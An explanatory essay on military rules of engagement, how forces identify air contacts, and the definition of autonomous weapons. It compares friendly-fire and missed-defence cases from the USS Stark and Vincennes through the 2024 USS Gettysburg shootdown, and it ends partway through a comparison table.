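# Rules of engagement for soldiers and autonomous weapons: literal rules, stated intent and the checking of threat reports

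## What rules of engagement do, and the two errors they trade against each other

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a military authority that set out when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. They apply to a sentry at a gate, a pilot near a border, the missile crew of a warship, and officers who activate weapons that can select and strike targets by themselves. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes ROE from missions and tactical instructions, which reach a unit through operation orders. For example, a unit's mission may be to hold a bridge, while its ROE determine whether it may shoot at a truck that runs the barrier there.

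Most real rules of engagement are secret, so four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted the Sanremo handbook as a text that officers of any country could read and train with. It lists numbered rules to choose from, with blanks to fill in. For example, someone drafting rules can pick the one that permits warning shots near certain "elements" and then name the elements.

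### Who issues the rules, and why they can only tighten the law

National authorities approve the rules. In a United Nations or NATO operation, the organisation's governing body may do so, with the agreement of the states that send troops. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules that apply to all operations abroad; the June 2005 edition was still current when the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) appeared. Lower-level commanders can add rules for one theatre or one mission. Military lawyers help to write the rules, but the commander is responsible for them. Some countries treat the rules as lawful orders and others as guidance.

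Law, policy and the mission all shape the rules of engagement. The law of armed conflict forbids, among other things, attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. As a matter of policy, a government may also withhold a certain weapon because of how its use would look abroad, or put some targets off limits to keep a conflict from spreading. The mission narrows the rules further. For example, a unit that goes overseas for an exercise may be allowed to fire only in self-defence.

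These added rules can only narrow what the law allows. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* notes that such rules are not part of the law of armed conflict and that the Geneva Conventions do not mention them. They are a government's instructions to its own forces, and they cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. For example, a commander may forbid every attack in which any civilian damage is foreseeable, which is far stricter than the law. But a commander may not permit an attack whose civilian harm would be excessive, and a soldier who acted on such permission would still break the law, because the law binds individuals as well as states.

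The same one-way rule applies within the chain of command. Cole and colleagues say a commander may tighten the rules set by superiors but never exceed them, and must ask if broader permission is needed. American commanders who tighten rules approved by the Secretary of Defense must report the change up the chain, which suggests that extra caution can also do harm.

Drafters also have to know what a commander may do when no rule covers an action, and the two handbooks differ on this. Under the Sanremo method, the commander must assume that he has no authority for the action beyond self-defence. Under the American standing rules, he may generally use any available weapon or tactic and reasonable force for the mission until someone restricts it, apart from certain measures that higher authority reserves to itself. A soldier who moves from one system to the other could therefore read a missing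 rule as either a ban or a permission.

### Firing because of what a target is, or because of what it does

A force may open fire on a target because of its status. Once an authorised official declares an army, militia or terrorist group hostile, a unit may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything. For example, a pilot in wartime may attack an enemy tank parked under trees with its engine off, even though the crew threatens nobody at that moment. The permission ends for anyone who surrenders or is too wounded or sick to fight.

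Where no such declaration exists, or the person in view does not belong to the declared force, the reason to fire has to come from that person's conduct. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own side or those it protects. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force, inferred from behaviour before any attack. If a man on a fishing skiff passing a warship in peacetime pulls a tarpaulin off a machine gun and swings the barrel towards the bridge, he has shown hostile intent. The crew need not wait for him to fire, which would be a hostile act.

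The American definitions go beyond this core to include force, or the threat of force, that would stop US forces from doing their duties, as when men threaten violence to keep a team from recovering a downed pilot. The meaning of "imminent" is also flexible. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* has forces at any level judge imminence from all the facts known at the time, and adds, "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." This allows a unit to act before it is too late, but it also leaves room for a nervous unit to act too early.

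Cole and colleagues break hostile intent into capability and intention, and they list behaviour that may reveal it: aiming a weapon, adopting an attack profile, closing to weapons-release range, illuminating a ship or aircraft with radar, passing on targeting information, laying mines, and ignoring warnings. They insist that no checklist settles the matter. They also list ways a unit can find out more, such as calling on the radio, changing course to see whether the other party follows, or firing a warning shot. Another is to illuminate the other party with fire-control radar, which guides weapons, but radar illumination is also on their list of signs of hostile intent. A captain who uses it to test the other party's intentions may therefore appear hostile himself.

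The two grounds for firing, status and conduct, depend on different facts and so lead to different mistakes. Firing based on status is a mistake if the target has been misidentified, for example if the tank under the trees isn't the enemy's. With conduct, the target's identity may be clear but its behavior can be misinterpreted, as when the man on the skiff was only moving his gun out of the spray.

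Rules of engagement only partly govern self-defence. In American practice, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or hostile intent, whatever limits the mission rules impose. The commander may restrict individual soldiers' right to fire in self-defence, because a soldier acting within a unit defends himself as part of it. Other countries let higher authorities limit the unit's right as well, and some do not regulate self-defence through rules of engagement at all. The Sanremo text allows force in self-defence only when peaceful alternatives have been exhausted, are unavailable or would not be enough, while under the American rules a unit should try to calm the situation first if time permits, but does not have to. Both limit force to what the defence needs, though the American rules allow a response heavier than the attack if a decisive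 response requires it.

### How a force decides what a contact is

Positive identification is the level of certainty that a force requires about what a target is before anyone may attack it. For an aircraft, the evidence can be a pilot's own sight of it, the place it took off from, its electronic emissions, or its reply to a coded radio challenge. When such evidence is missing, air defenders can rely on procedure. They treat an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to an agreed corridor, height and time, and may treat it as hostile if it does not. Procedure is less reliable because defenders can mistake a damaged bomber returning along the wrong corridor for an enemy, or an enemy who knows the right corridor for a friendly aircraft.

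The coded challenge is known as identification friend or foe (IFF), though it cannot identify a foe. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends out a radio signal, and a transponder in the aircraft being challenged answers with a code. In the encrypted military modes, the transponder can give a valid answer only if it holds the right key for that period, so a valid answer is good evidence of a friend. Airliners' transponders can answer the unencrypted modes shared with air traffic control, but not the encrypted ones.

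An aircraft that doesn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query may be hostile, or it may be a friend whose transponder has failed, whose crew loaded the wrong key or forgot to switch the transponder on, or whose reply the interrogator missed. The system can therefore confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile.

A missile battery's response to an unidentified aircraft depends on its weapons control status, an air-defence order with three settings. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Weapons tight also lets them fire at targets identified as hostile. Weapons free lets them fire at anything not identified as friendly.

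| Weapons control status | Contact identified as hostile | Contact that nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| Tight | May fire | Do not fire |
| Free | May fire | May fire |

Under tight, a battery may fire only at aircraft shown to be hostile, while under free it may fire at any aircraft not shown to be friendly. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder may have no way to identify itself. A higher headquarters may also reserve the decision on each engagement. If a battery loses all contact with that headquarters, its commander decides using the rules and status he last received, which may no longer fit the situation.

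### Weapons that choose the target themselves

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This wording is close to the current US definition, set in January 2023 by the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the directive dropped the word "human", which the 2012 version had placed before "operator", but the meaning has hardly changed because the new text defines an operator as a person. The US definition, as printed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes systems that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input.

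The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a similar definition. According to Outlook India's (2026) account of the ICRC's position, sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape, movement or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile that people defined beforehand. The person who activates the weapon may know the profile but not which object the weapon will strike, or when.

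A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous under the definition above, because a person at a distance chooses the target and gives the order to fire, even if software keeps the aircraft level or finds its way. Software that only recommends targets does not meet the definition either. It may sort images and mark a vehicle, but an operator decides whether to attack it. Neither the absence of a pilot on board nor the presence of artificial intelligence determines whether a weapon is autonomous. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that carry out much of an interception by themselves after an operator has picked the target and ordered the attack. Because the operator makes those decisions, these drones are not autonomous under this definition.

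A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed three civilians, is harder to classify. According to Outlook India, an investigation by The New York Times found that people had steered the drone towards the station and that software on board then appeared to choose the exact aim point, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from the wreckage and from Ukrainian officers and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. If the account is right, whether the weapon "selected the target" depends on whether the target was the station or the exact aim point within it.

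These issues predate the drones. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can search for incoming missiles, track them and open fire without any further act by the crew once they have set it to automatic. It was built this way because a sea-skimming missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The rules of engagement for such a weapon have to govern its settings and the decision to switch it on, because nobody will consult them at the moment of firing.

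### Wrongful fire and missed defence

Rules on opening fire can fail in two ways. Wrongful fire is force used on someone or something the rules were meant to spare, including friendly forces. Missed defence is the failure to use force against a real attacker in time. Neither term assigns blame. Firing on an airliner through an honest and reasonable mistake is still wrongful fire, whether or not anyone broke the law.

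A hypothetical radar contact shows how the two errors are linked. A warship in a tense strait detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying straight towards it at 250 metres a second. The aircraft will be overhead in 160 seconds and has not answered the IFF challenge. It could be an attacker, or an airliner whose crew is listening to another frequency.

Suppose the ship has a loose rule, which is to fire at any such aircraft that has ignored two radio calls by the time it is 20 kilometres away. A stricter rule also requires the aircraft to have switched on a targeting radar. Suppose too that the same picture appears on the ship's screen a hundred times, and that the aircraft is an attacker in ten cases and harmless in ninety. Under the strict rule, say, six attackers switch on a targeting radar in time for the ship to shoot them down, and four get through. The ship also shoots down one harmless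 aircraft because its equipment mistakes an ordinary radar for a targeting radar. Under the loose rule, only one attacker gets through, by answering the calls with a lie, but the ship shoots down nine harmless aircraft that fail to answer. Loosening the rule cuts missed defences from four to one and raises wrongful fire from one to nine.

Whether the looser rule is better depends on how one weighs the two losses. It adds eleven shootings, of which three stop an attacker and eight hit someone harmless. If *M* is the harm from one missed defence and *W* the harm from one wrongful shooting, loosening the rule is worthwhile only if 3*M* is greater than 8*W*, so an attack that gets through must count as more than two and two-thirds times as bad as a downed airliner. In general, if *p* is the chance that a contact is an attacker, firing has the lower expected harm only when *p* is greater than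 *W* / (*W* + *M*). Nobody on a ship's bridge does this calculation, and people will reasonably disagree about *W* and *M*, but any rule that permits fire short of certainty implies some relative weight for the two harms, whether or not it is written down.

The answer also depends on the setting. Suppose the same ship is in a peaceful sea, where ten attackers hide among ten thousand harmless aircraft, and every aircraft behaves as before. Loosening the rule still stops three more attacks, but the ship now shoots down almost nine hundred more harmless aircraft. That would be unacceptable in peacetime, even if someone might defend the looser rule in war. This is a good reason to use rules of engagement to control the transition from peacetime to combat, one of the uses listed in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*. It also explains why a commander facing a mass raid may knowingly accept weaker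 identification, and more danger to his own aircraft, so that fewer attackers reach what he is defending.

Tight rules can also put people at risk. Gaston (2017) examined the narrow view of self-defence that most European countries derive from ordinary domestic law. It can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats, which endangers them and the civilians they are there to protect. One British soldier spoke of "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags", which is a personal judgement rather than a casualty count. Rules of engagement could have partly compensated by granting wider authority to respond, but Gaston found that policy or tactical restrictions often made that authority unavailable in Afghanistan.

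Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once. If a fighter can fly alongside the contact and look at it, the ship does not have to choose between risking its own crew and risking the passengers. Bad evidence makes both errors more likely. If the console wrongly attributes another aircraft's targeting radar to the airliner, the airliner appears to meet every condition of the strict rule, and the ship fires on it while following the rule.

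The drafter of that ship's rules therefore has to settle two questions. The first is whether to give the crew or the weapon a literal rule to apply as written ("two calls, 20 kilometres, targeting radar on"), or to state the purpose, which is to protect the ship and spare the airliners, and rely on them to act on it when the literal conditions do not fit the situation. The second is what the crew or the weapon should do when a threat report may be false. A threat report is any message, sensor classification or intelligence product that identifies something as hostile.

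## Aircraft mistaken for attackers, and attackers mistaken for friends: what investigations found

In May 1987 an American warship in the Persian Gulf failed to defend itself against a real attacker, and in July 1988 another shot down an airliner. Investigations found that the rules of engagement already allowed the first ship to fire, and that the second ship's own computers showed the supposed attacker behaving like an airliner. Although the US Navy changed its rules between the two incidents, the findings do not support blaming a strict rule for the first and a loose rule for the second, as in the radar example above.

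### USS Stark, 1987

The frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which both countries attacked merchant ships. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated what happened to the Stark, and his June 1987 report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with deletions, quotes the rules then in force. A captain had the right and the responsibility to protect his ship against an attack or the imminent threat of one. He was to ask an approaching aircraft to identify itself, then warn it, then do something to get its attention. The rules included the statement, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Staff officers had told the Stark's crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

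The threat report that reached the Stark on the evening of 17 May was correct. An airborne radar aircraft was tracking an Iraqi Mirage fighter, and another American ship, USS Coontz, radioed the fighter's position every three to five minutes and described it as flying a ship-attack profile. At 8:15 p.m. the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told his tactical action officer, the lieutenant running the ship's defence from its combat information centre, to watch the track closely.

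The lieutenant and his watch nevertheless expected the fighter to fly past, and got ready to collect data for the form they would have to file. At 9:02 a petty officer told the lieutenant that it would pass within four nautical miles. A minute later, with the Mirage 43 miles away, the petty officer asked to send the standard radio warning, and the lieutenant answered, "No, wait." At 9:05 the fighter turned towards the ship from 32.5 miles, inside the 38-mile range of its Exocet missiles, and nobody noticed the turn for about two minutes. The fighter launched its first missile at 9:07. The Stark's first radio call went out at 9:08, and left out the course and speed that would have told the pilot the call was meant for him. Two missiles hit the ship about a minute later and killed 37 sailors.

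Several people could have corrected the lieutenant. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had come into the room on an administrative errand about five minutes before the attack and did not ask what was going on. Brindel had gone to his cabin, and no one told him that the ship's radar had picked up the fighter. A lookout saw a missile coming, but his warning reached the bridge and a sailor on the telephone circuit, not the lieutenant. The Phalanx gun could fire without the crew, but not while it was in standby, and the technician in charge of it had gone to the toilet.

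Sharp concluded that the Stark could have defended itself without taking the first hit if its crew had used its weapons properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The ship never fired a weapon, though its rules did not forbid it. The Navy let Brindel and the ship's weapons officer resign without courts-martial.

The Iraqi pilot also appears to have made a mistake. Iraq maintained that he believed his target was inside a war zone that Iran had declared, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It* reported. American tracking data put the ship nearly 20 miles outside the zone. If Iraq's account is true, the pilot relied on the ship's location instead of identifying it, and he got the location wrong.

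### What changed between the Stark and the Vincennes

Four days after the attack, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) quoted Admiral Bernsen, who spoke for the American ships in the Gulf, as saying that the rules had not changed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a later revision in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that the new rules clarified commanders' authority to protect themselves once someone had shown hostile intent. The Navy stressed that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships and people. In September 1987 the United States also warned aircraft operators that an aircraft in the Gulf that failed to identify itself or flew in a threatening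 way could be at risk.

The published reports leave out most of the text of both sets of rules, so readers cannot compare them line by line. But the 1987 rules clearly allowed captains to act before the first hit. As far as the record shows, the Navy mainly changed the emphasis, telling its captains to worry more about failing to defend their ships. Every ship that arrived afterwards, including the cruiser USS Vincennes, received a briefing on the current rules and on past experience in the Gulf.

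### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. One of its two guns had jammed, and to keep the other pointed at the boats the ship was turning so hard, at 30 knots, that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. During the fight an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civil traffic, and headed towards the cruiser. The ship's radar detected it immediately, at 47 nautical miles. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing some 290 people.

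Under the rule in force, the primary responsibility of the captain, Will Rogers, was to defend his ship against an attack or the threat of an imminent one. The threat report came from inside the ship. An operator first labelled the contact as unknown and assumed hostile. The sailor responsible for identification then saw a Mode II reply on his IFF set. Mode II is a military mode, and intelligence had linked the code in the reply to Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of Rogers.

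Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes analysed. They showed only a civil code, in Mode III, for the whole flight. How the IFF set worked most likely explains the military reply. The set picked up replies only from a limited band of range, which the operator had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. He had placed the band over Bandar Abbas at the start and seems to have left it there as the airliner flew on. Signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so the set may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

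The crew's account also conflicted with the tapes on other points. After the shooting, the Vincennes sent headquarters a description of its target in which almost every detail that had made the aircraft look dangerous was wrong.

| | What the crew reported or believed | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude near the time of firing | 7,800 feet and descending | About 13,000 feet and climbing |
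| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode II, matching an F-14 | Mode III only, a civil code |
| Flight path | Veering into an attack position | Steady course inside its 20-mile-wide airway |

The false reports of a descent came mainly from a petty officer who called out the aircraft's range and altitude at every opportunity, because he feared that the gun battle was distracting his superiors. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. Two Navy medical officers attributed his error to stress, fatigue and "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected data that did not fit. Three others on watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, though they may have got the idea from him.

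The air-warfare officer beside Rogers was best placed to stop the error. He passed on the report of a descent as fact without looking at the console in front of him, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. Another officer had jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The identification operator had consulted the ship's list of civil flights. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers would have had to ask for it or look at a smaller display that he did not normally use.

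The task force commander could have provided another check. Rogers told him that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to engage it. The commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. But he had no time to verify the report, so his approval rested on the same mistaken identification as the request.

The radio warnings did little to test whether the aircraft was a fighter. Some went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so an Airbus crew would probably not have known the calls were for them even if they had been listening. Others went out on the civil distress frequency and addressed an unidentified aircraft on a given course and speed. Fogarty found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them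 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft, so a watch officer would have learned to expect a warplane.

The crew of another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, saw the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Their captain judged it to be no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no military radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and he had seen similar flights before. Some of his crew were shouting that it was an airliner. The published timeline, which has many deletions, shows no message passing the captain's judgement to the Vincennes. The comparison is not entirely fair to Rogers, because the aircraft was flying towards his ship, which was also fighting gunboats. Still, it shows that experienced officers could judge this contact correctly in the same few minutes.

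Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, and that no one in the Navy had been culpably negligent. He held that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly low near a battle that had been going on for hours. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from his combat system.

Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure. Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information had decided the outcome, and had the letter withdrawn. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe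 is right, correcting the altitude report would not have been enough, because the airliner would still have been assumed hostile by default and would have had only minutes to prove it was harmless.

It is unclear how much the memory of the Stark contributed. Fogarty named it among the human factors that had to be considered, but neither he nor the reviewers attributed the shooting to the revised rules. Rogers had said he would engage at 20 miles, but he held his fire at that distance because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. He was looking for evidence that it was not a threat when his crew gave him false information suggesting that it was.

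The first public accounts repeated the crew's errors. On the day of the shooting, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). Crowe initially told reporters that the aircraft had been fast, diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared these claims with Fogarty's findings. Early official statements about such cases deserve little weight until someone has checked them against the recordings.

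### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown close enough to look at the helicopters first, unlike the crews in the Gulf, who had only minutes and could not see their target.

The fighters were enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights. Their rules let them attack Iraqi military aircraft in the zone, but they had to identify an aircraft first. Standing orders required fighters to search the area before anyone else entered it. The pilots therefore believed that no friendly aircraft was ahead of them, but the Army helicopters routinely went in before the fighters.

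The threat report built up over about eight minutes. The lead pilot found slow, low contacts on his radar and challenged them electronically. That check failed because the helicopters were transmitting a code for flights outside Iraq. Nobody had told their crews to use a different code inside the zone. The encrypted challenge also got no steady friendly reply, and investigators never fully established why. The pilot then flew past and took the helicopters for Soviet-built Hinds, which Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds. When his wingman also reported seeing two helicopters, the leader took this as confirmation, although the wingman had not identified the type.

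An airborne radar crew was controlling the flights and could have prevented the attack. Earlier that morning, the crew had spoken to the helicopter crews and labelled the helicopters as friendly on their screens. They then lost track of them, and when the fighter pilots reported their contacts, no one on the radar plane realized that these were the same helicopters.

The Air Force's accident board, under Major General James Andrus, blamed a chain of failures: the pilots' misidentification, the radar crew's failure to step in, the Army helicopters' poor integration with the rest of the operation, and the failure of electronic identification. A court martial acquitted the only officer it tried, the senior director on the radar aircraft. The rule required the pilots to identify the aircraft, and they believed they had. The second pilot's check added little because he already knew what his leader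 had decided the aircraft were.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three men on board. In both cases the system's software first classified the aircraft as a missile.

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot battery tracked it. The software compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. This changed which rule applied, because the crew could fire in self-defence at a missile aimed at the battery. They had about a minute to decide.

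The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad. They covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, whether or not Iraq had them, so a descending aircraft could match them. The battery challenged the Tornado in the encrypted IFF mode and got no answer. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the aircraft's crew had no way of noticing. The battery could not use an unencrypted mode as a second check because nobody had given it the codes. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could not readily consult a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace.

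The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence against such missiles. Their training had prepared them to react quickly to generic threats, but had done much less to prepare them to recognise a false alarm. They applied the rules correctly to false information, so following the rules more carefully would not have saved the Tornado.

On 2 April another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but no one was hurt. The F-16 pilot was correctly warned that a radar was tracking him, but he mistook it for an enemy radar.

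The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It judged that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust its software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, in which people would react too slowly. But the actual war involved a few enemy missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights, so even a low rate of misclassification was likely to produce an error.

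A missile label is particularly dangerous because it can lead a crew to dismiss evidence that the label is wrong. An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF challenge leaves room for doubt, but no one expects a missile to answer, so a crew that believes the label will see a failed challenge as normal. The same problem occurred two decades later on a much more modern network.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

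In the early hours of 22 December 2024, Red Sea time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025, along with three others into accidents on the same deployment (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the inquiry.

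The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships in the area, and the carrier's group had just carried out its first strikes on Houthi positions. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence. Published accounts do not give the wording of its rules of engagement, and Breaking Defense described the report on this incident as the most heavily redacted of those released. But nobody disputes that a ship under missile attack may shoot down a missile, so the decision to fire depended on whether these contacts were missiles.

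The most detailed account is The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Its pilot saw the ship launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi weapon, until the missile turned towards him. He and his weapon systems officer ejected before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. The crew of a second jet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. Their pilot accelerated, ready to eject. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea, and they landed safely.

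According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025), the cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. and targeted a third Super Hornet without firing at it. These times are probably Greenwich time on 21 December, because the article places the incident just before midnight Zulu, the military term for Greenwich time. However, Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* gives the same hour as local time.

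Several sources of evidence that should have contradicted the missile label were faulty or missing:

- The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently. It sometimes showed old replies, did not display the newest encrypted mode, or failed to match replies with tracks from the network that combines the ships' radar data.
- Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
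- The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

The people on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working, which was arguably worse than the fault itself. A crew that knows its IFF is down will disregard a missing reply, but one that doesn't know may take it as a sign that the contact is not a friend. Sailors had noticed the frequent failures, but nobody had reported them properly up the chain of command.

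The crew also had little recent practice with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days before. The crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, so the ship's officers had missed a chance to learn what to expect from the returning jets.

Even so, there was enough good information to stop the shooting. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts despite what investigators called "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. Elsewhere in the group, a legal officer noticed friendly track symbols on a contact that others were treating as a missile, according to Defense-Aerospace. Soon afterwards someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." People aboard the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease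 fire, and aircrews received conflicting information from the carrier and the cruiser. The Navy had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Seck reported that commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for a subordinate speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense reported that the investigators found too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. On the Vincennes, the technology had been right, but the crew had believed each other instead. Together, the two cases don't support a general instruction to trust either the machine or the people, but in both, a check against a separate source would have helped.

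The main finding, as quoted by The War Zone, was that the captain was wrong to fire, given the "totality of information available" to him. Investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had put him in a bad position. But they held that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew, that his decision to fire was not prudent, and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

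This is a stricter standard than the Navy had used for the Vincennes. In 1988 Crowe asked what was in Rogers's mind and concluded that there had been "no other prudent or responsible course". By the 2025 test, a correct altitude on a console an arm's length from the captain would have counted against the decision to fire. The two cases differ in other ways, since the earlier crew was fighting gunboats at close range, and investigating the loss of a jet is politically easier than investigating the deaths of 290 civilians. But the newer test is more useful to anyone who writes rules, because it depends on what the crew could have known and so gives a commander a reason to find out which sensors are broken before the shooting starts.

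The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship a little more than a month later. The Washington Times described this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause. Officials told reporters that they had taken action against those involved but would not disclose what it was. They also said that the IFF problem affected ships other than cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct faults in the Aegis combat system. The Vincennes had carried an early version of Aegis.

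### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at the start of March 2026, while American and Israeli forces were striking Iran and Iran was firing missiles and drones at several Gulf states. According to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*, US Central Command attributed the losses to an "apparent friendly fire incident", said that Kuwait had acknowledged it, and reported that all six crew members had ejected and were in stable condition. Social media accounts probably run from Iran claimed that Iranian missiles had hit the jets, but nobody had verified this.

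Little else is established. NDTV described Kuwait's ground-based missile systems and reported analysts' suggestions of human error or poor communication between old and new equipment, but noted that no details were available of how the jets had been shot down. Its account does not establish which weapon fired, what its operators saw, what their rules permitted or whether the jets' IFF was working. In June 2026 CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reported, citing unnamed sources, that one of the pilots had been shot down again over Iran about a month later, but this does not help explain the first loss. No inquiry appears to have been published by early October 2026.

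The loss of three aircraft in one incident suggests that the problem continued after the first shot. Investigators would need to know the timing of the shots to tell whether anyone had a chance to stop the later ones.

### Tower 22, 2024

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens of others. The United States blamed groups backed by Iran. In an early explanation cited in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), two unnamed American officials said that the attacking drone had come in low while an American drone was returning to the base. The defenders may have mistaken the attacker for the American drone, the reverse of the Gettysburg's error, and so made no attempt to shoot it down.

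That was a preliminary conclusion a day after the attack, not the result of an investigation. Other press reports in the following days, also based on officials' early assessments, suggested that the defenders had never detected the low-flying drone. If operators saw the drone and thought it was theirs, they needed a better way to tell friendly drones apart, such as an agreed return route and time. If they never saw it, no rule about identification could have helped, and the base needed a better radar. The public evidence used here does not show which account is right, and the rules the defenders were following are not public.

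### The cases compared

The table separates failures in the rule from failures in the threat report and in how people read the report. "Unknown" means the public record is inconclusive.

| Case | Error | The rule | The threat report | The reading of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Missed defence | Allowed defence before the first hit | Correct | Failed: the watch expected the fighter to fly past |
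| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Wrongful fire | Allowed fire on an apparent imminent threat; the default label "assumed hostile" may have contributed | Failed: false F-14 identification and false descent | Failed: nobody checked the altitude on the console |
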